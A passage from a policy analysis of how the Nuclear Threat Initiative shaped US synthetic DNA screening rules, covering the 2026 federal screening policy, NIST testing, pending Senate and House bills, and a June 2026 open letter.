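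The framework offers little support for this argument. OSTP let providers choose among commercial services, open-source software and their own tools, and kept that choice in the September revision. The Common Mechanism would qualify as open-source software, but the framework's main text neither mentions it nor requires its use. HHS's guidance does name BLAST, the government's own free program for comparing sequences. HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) also sends providers to the federal center that runs BLAST. Officials could therefore point to a free option without NTI's help, although companies using BLAST still had to do the costly work of interpreting the matches.

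NTI also adapted its software to the government's rules. When it announced the consortium's letter to HHS, NTI (2022) promised that the group would keep its approach consistent with the draft guidance. The Common Mechanism may therefore resemble US policy partly because NTI followed HHS.

The best evidence for the practical value of NTI's work is the monthly testing of providers' screening that NIST began in August 2025. NIST runs the tests through agreements with IBBIS, the research nonprofit MITRE and SecureDNA, which offers free screening software. Each month a provider can obtain 1,000 sequences, mark the ones it would flag and return its answers for scoring. To pass, it must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences among the 400 that count toward the score, and get more than 75% of the answers right overall. By July 2026 the median provider was catching about 97% of the dangerous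 sequences. The tests gave IBBIS, which NTI had founded, a working role in federal screening policy, but IBBIS shared that role with the two other organizations, and the tests began three months after Trump had ordered the framework's replacement.

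## The 2026 screening policy and the bills in Congress

In February 2025, a few weeks after revoking the AI order, the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. NTI urged the administration to keep and strengthen the 2024 screening framework. The White House issued a stronger policy in November 2026, but it still applies only to people and institutions with federal research money, and NTI wants Congress to cover everyone else.

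### NTI's advice on the AI Action Plan

Two consultants wrote NTI's comment to OSTP. Carter and Teran, in *Response to RFI*, set out four priorities:

- Strengthen the screening framework and commit to updating it every two years, because both AI and biotechnology change quickly.
- Give more weight to the US AI Safety Institute, which could bring virologists and molecular biologists together with AI companies that lacked such expertise.
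- Support research on safeguards for AI models trained on biological data and for AI agents that do laboratory work. Methods for judging the risks of both were still poor.
- Lead international efforts on AI safety and DNA order screening, partly so that US companies would not have to compete with less careful foreign ones.

They did not ask for legal duties on AI developers. They pointed out that the institute worked with companies rather than regulating them, and argued that safeguards would help US products compete.

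NTI sent its comment to OSTP, the office that would write the new screening policy, before Trump ordered it to do so. NTI's timing and channel were therefore better here than for the AI order. But the comment contained little that OSTP could have copied, since the only specific change it proposed to the framework was the two-year update. Trump had already told OSTP to rewrite the framework when the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan named screening as a critical safeguard, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

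### The 2025 biosafety order and the delay

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, on May 5, 2025. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework and called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Verifiability mattered most because the existing framework relied on companies' own statements.

In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the order's plan to strengthen screening and asked for incentives to help companies comply, especially if the administration extended the rules beyond federally funded research. Its main concern was the order's pause on gain-of-function research, which changes features of a pathogen such as how easily it spreads. The order did not define this research well, and NTI feared that a broad reading could halt large areas of American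 life science.

The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025 without a new framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that the order had left the old framework's status uncertain. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what further powers it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). A month later, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, could not determine whether OSTP had carried out the order (Legis1, 2026). The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

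### What the 2026 policy requires

Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the system will work. A supplier verifies the customer and runs every order of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that NIST has verified. NIST maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so suppliers no longer decide for themselves what counts as dangerous.

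The operator of the screening software reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier separately reports any concern it cannot resolve, and must keep its records for at least eight years, up from three under the 2024 framework. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorized. Manufacturers may allow limited offline use, but only under conditions that NIST has verified.

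A violation of the new policy can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also links compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The 2024 framework had no comparable penalties. The new rules take effect in phases and reach full force in October 2027.

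### How the policy compares with what NTI and others wanted

Other groups besides NTI also sought to influence OSTP. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) recommended regular updates to the standards and ways to assess screening. In July 2025, ARI asked for outside checks on companies' compliance and for rules that covered entire institutions, not just their federally funded projects.

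| Request | Who asked | The 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Make benchtop machines send sequences for screening before printing, where feasible | NTI, 2023 | Yes; machines must refuse jobs that verified software has not authorized |
| Put a legal duty on every provider | NTI, 2023 | No; only suppliers to federally funded buyers |
| Update the rules every two years | Carter and Teran for NTI, 2025 | Review at least every four years |
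| Add incentives for compliance | NTI, 2025 | Mainly penalties, plus access to federally funded customers |
| Check companies' compliance from outside | ARI, 2025 | Yes; NIST verifies and tests |
| Cover whole institutions | ARI, 2025 | Partly; one violation can count against the institution |
| Assess screening and update standards regularly | EBRC, 2025 | Yes, though reviews may be four years apart |

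The policy's biggest improvement is outside verification, which NTI did not ask for in its two 2025 statements. EBRC and ARI did, but they deserve little credit because Trump's order had already called for "verifiable" screening before they wrote, and Biden's AI order had directed NIST in 2023 to develop ways of checking compliance.

NTI has a better claim to have influenced the policy on benchtop synthesizers, because the new rule is very close to the proposal in its May 2023 report. However, OSTP had already adopted built-in screening in the 2024 framework, so the 2026 policy mostly tightened an existing requirement. The White House also chose an interval for updates twice as long as the one NTI had proposed.

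### Three buyers under the old and new rules

To see whom the new policy affects, suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant, a startup with only private funding and the owner of an older benchtop synthesizer all want the same DNA containing a sequence of concern.

| Buyer | 2024 framework | 2026 policy in full force |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Must use a provider that says it follows the framework | Must use a certified supplier with NIST-verified software |
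| Private startup | May buy from anyone | May buy from anyone |
| Owner of an older synthesizer | No screening duty for a machine already in use | No screening duty for a machine already in use |

Under the 2024 framework, the university laboratory's provider should have noticed the sequence and asked for evidence of a legitimate use, but nobody outside the company had to check that it did. Under the 2026 policy, verified software flags the order and federal authorities learn of it. If the laboratory buys from an uncertified supplier instead, the whole university could lose funding.

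Whether the startup's order is screened depends on the supplier. A supplier that also serves universities will probably screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward, but no rule requires it to. The startup could also find a supplier that has only private customers and does not screen.

Someone with access to a DNA synthesizer doesn't need to order DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told the journal *Science* that the policy applies only to newly made synthesizers and leaves the many machines already in laboratories open to misuse. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. 王 (2026) relayed these remarks in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, along with those of two other American scientists.

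### Objections to the policy

NTI's main objection is that the rules don't cover private buyers. The White House wrote that agencies should apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. In the policy's preamble, the White House acknowledged that responsible companies have had to compete with rivals that skip safeguards. Suppliers with only private customers can still skip them.

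Kevin Esvelt of MIT also criticized the policy's limit to federally funded researchers, though he hoped it would push companies to screen all their customers. He welcomed the policy as a start that would make DNA harder to misuse, but thought that some key terms were vague and that a determined buyer could still evade screening. Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only in the US and that people can obtain a dangerous pathogen without ordering DNA. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

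The new system also depends heavily on NIST. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. The policy itself makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This is a serious weakness, because suppliers cannot use verified software until NIST has verified some. NIST's record is mixed. It had not finished the work required by Biden's AI order when that order ended, but its monthly tests of providers are under way.

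A later president could also revise or withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. NTI and ARI both see legislation as the remedy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found that the screening policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on the developers of AI models or biological design tools. A separate White House policy of July 2026 restricts some dangerous experiments that begin with computer-generated designs. It prohibits purely computational work, including developing design software, only if an "entity of concern", such as one from a country of concern, is involved. The limited coverage of AI developers was not a defeat for NTI, because its 2025 comment had asked for research and better testing of AI models, not for legal duties on their developers.

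### From Capitol Hill to S. 3741

NTI had taken its case to Congress well before the new policy appeared. On September 10, 2025, it held an event on Capitol Hill with Senator Todd Young, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, Sarah Carter and Sam Weiss Evans of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Afterward, in *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, NTI made four requests:

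- Create a national agency to coordinate biotechnology governance and biosecurity, as the commission had recommended.
- Spend at least 1 to 2% of federal biotechnology investment on biosafety and biosecurity. That would be $150 million to $300 million of the $15 billion over five years that the commission wanted.
- Review biosecurity risks before awarding research grants, and require federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from providers that screen.
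- Give at least $8 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute.

The third request was narrower than the universal legal duty Yassif had sought in 2023, although NTI also told Congress that only legislation could provide a comprehensive and enforceable system.

On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced a bill that would go further, S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make providers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would cover every provider that sells to US customers, whoever funds them, and, according to a summary by ARI (2026), makers of benchtop synthesizers.

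Commerce would have one year to issue the rules and would review them at least every two years. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), providers would undergo audits and help detect dangerous orders that a customer has split among suppliers, using methods that protect customers' privacy. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. The bill would also set up a "governance sandbox" in which officials could test rules and standards.

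The two-year review interval is the one NTI had proposed to OSTP a year earlier. NTI endorsed the bill, and Hayley Severance, then acting head of NTI | bio, called it "a critical opportunity" to build biosecurity into the American bioeconomy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) also praised the bill.

S. 3741 only loosely matches Yassif's 2023 request for a dedicated, independent biosecurity office. The bill would centralize the security of DNA synthesis under the Commerce Department, which has many other responsibilities. For biosecurity more broadly, it would order a government-wide assessment of who is responsible for what, with a 90-day task for the White House. The assessment could lead to an office like the one Yassif described, but ordering it is a much smaller step than creating the office.

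This part of the bill seems to owe more to the biotechnology commission than to NTI. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the commission's proposal for oversight reform partly inspired it. Evans had spoken at NTI's September event, and Young, an honorary director of NTI, chaired the commission when it made the proposal. NTI had also signed a joint comment to the commission in 2024. Those contacts gave NTI a way to influence the commission, but by late 2025 NTI was endorsing the commission's plan for an agency rather than promoting its own.

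ARI traces the bill's momentum to several sources, including the April 2024 letter from ten members of Congress, the executive orders of both presidents, the commission's final report and the AI Action Plan. The letter had cited NTI's work, so NTI is at least indirectly part of that history. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the wider momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. It also lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks. That risk is relevant to NTI because of its ties to Twist Bioscience.

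### The June 2026 open letter

On June 3, 2026, scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) names two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), as the main organizers.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among its signatories. Leaders of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed, as did Endy, Esvelt, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Becky Mackelprang of EBRC. Jaime Yassif signed as a former NTI vice president. NTI supported the letter through its president and chief executive, Christine Wormuth, who signed it, but was not one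 of its main organizers.

The signatories asked Congress to act before its session ended and suggested that states consider their own rules. They called the evidence on how much AI already increases biological risk "genuinely mixed", but argued that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They also wanted providers to keep records of orders so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial checks. Wormuth added that screening should be one of several layers of defense, along with managed access, which limits who can use sensitive tools.

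The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, listed the letter's proposals among the options that members might consider. Five months after the letter, the White House extended the record-keeping period, but the signatories had addressed their request to legislators and had not said how long the period should be.

### NTI's plan for a single bill

The House has two bills of its own. Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced the narrower one, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, in April 2025. It would have NIST develop technical standards for screening. The other, H.R. 10197, is a bipartisan bill on the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. Its sponsors introduced it on August 31, 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

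A week after the White House published its policy, when neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had become law, NTI called on the bills' sponsors and committee leaders to merge them. It wants the combined bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal money. Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, the same timetable as S. 3741. NIST would have legal authority to test screening software, including against sequences designed by AI. NTI also wants the checks to apply to sales to foreign customers.

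NTI hopes the bill will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill.
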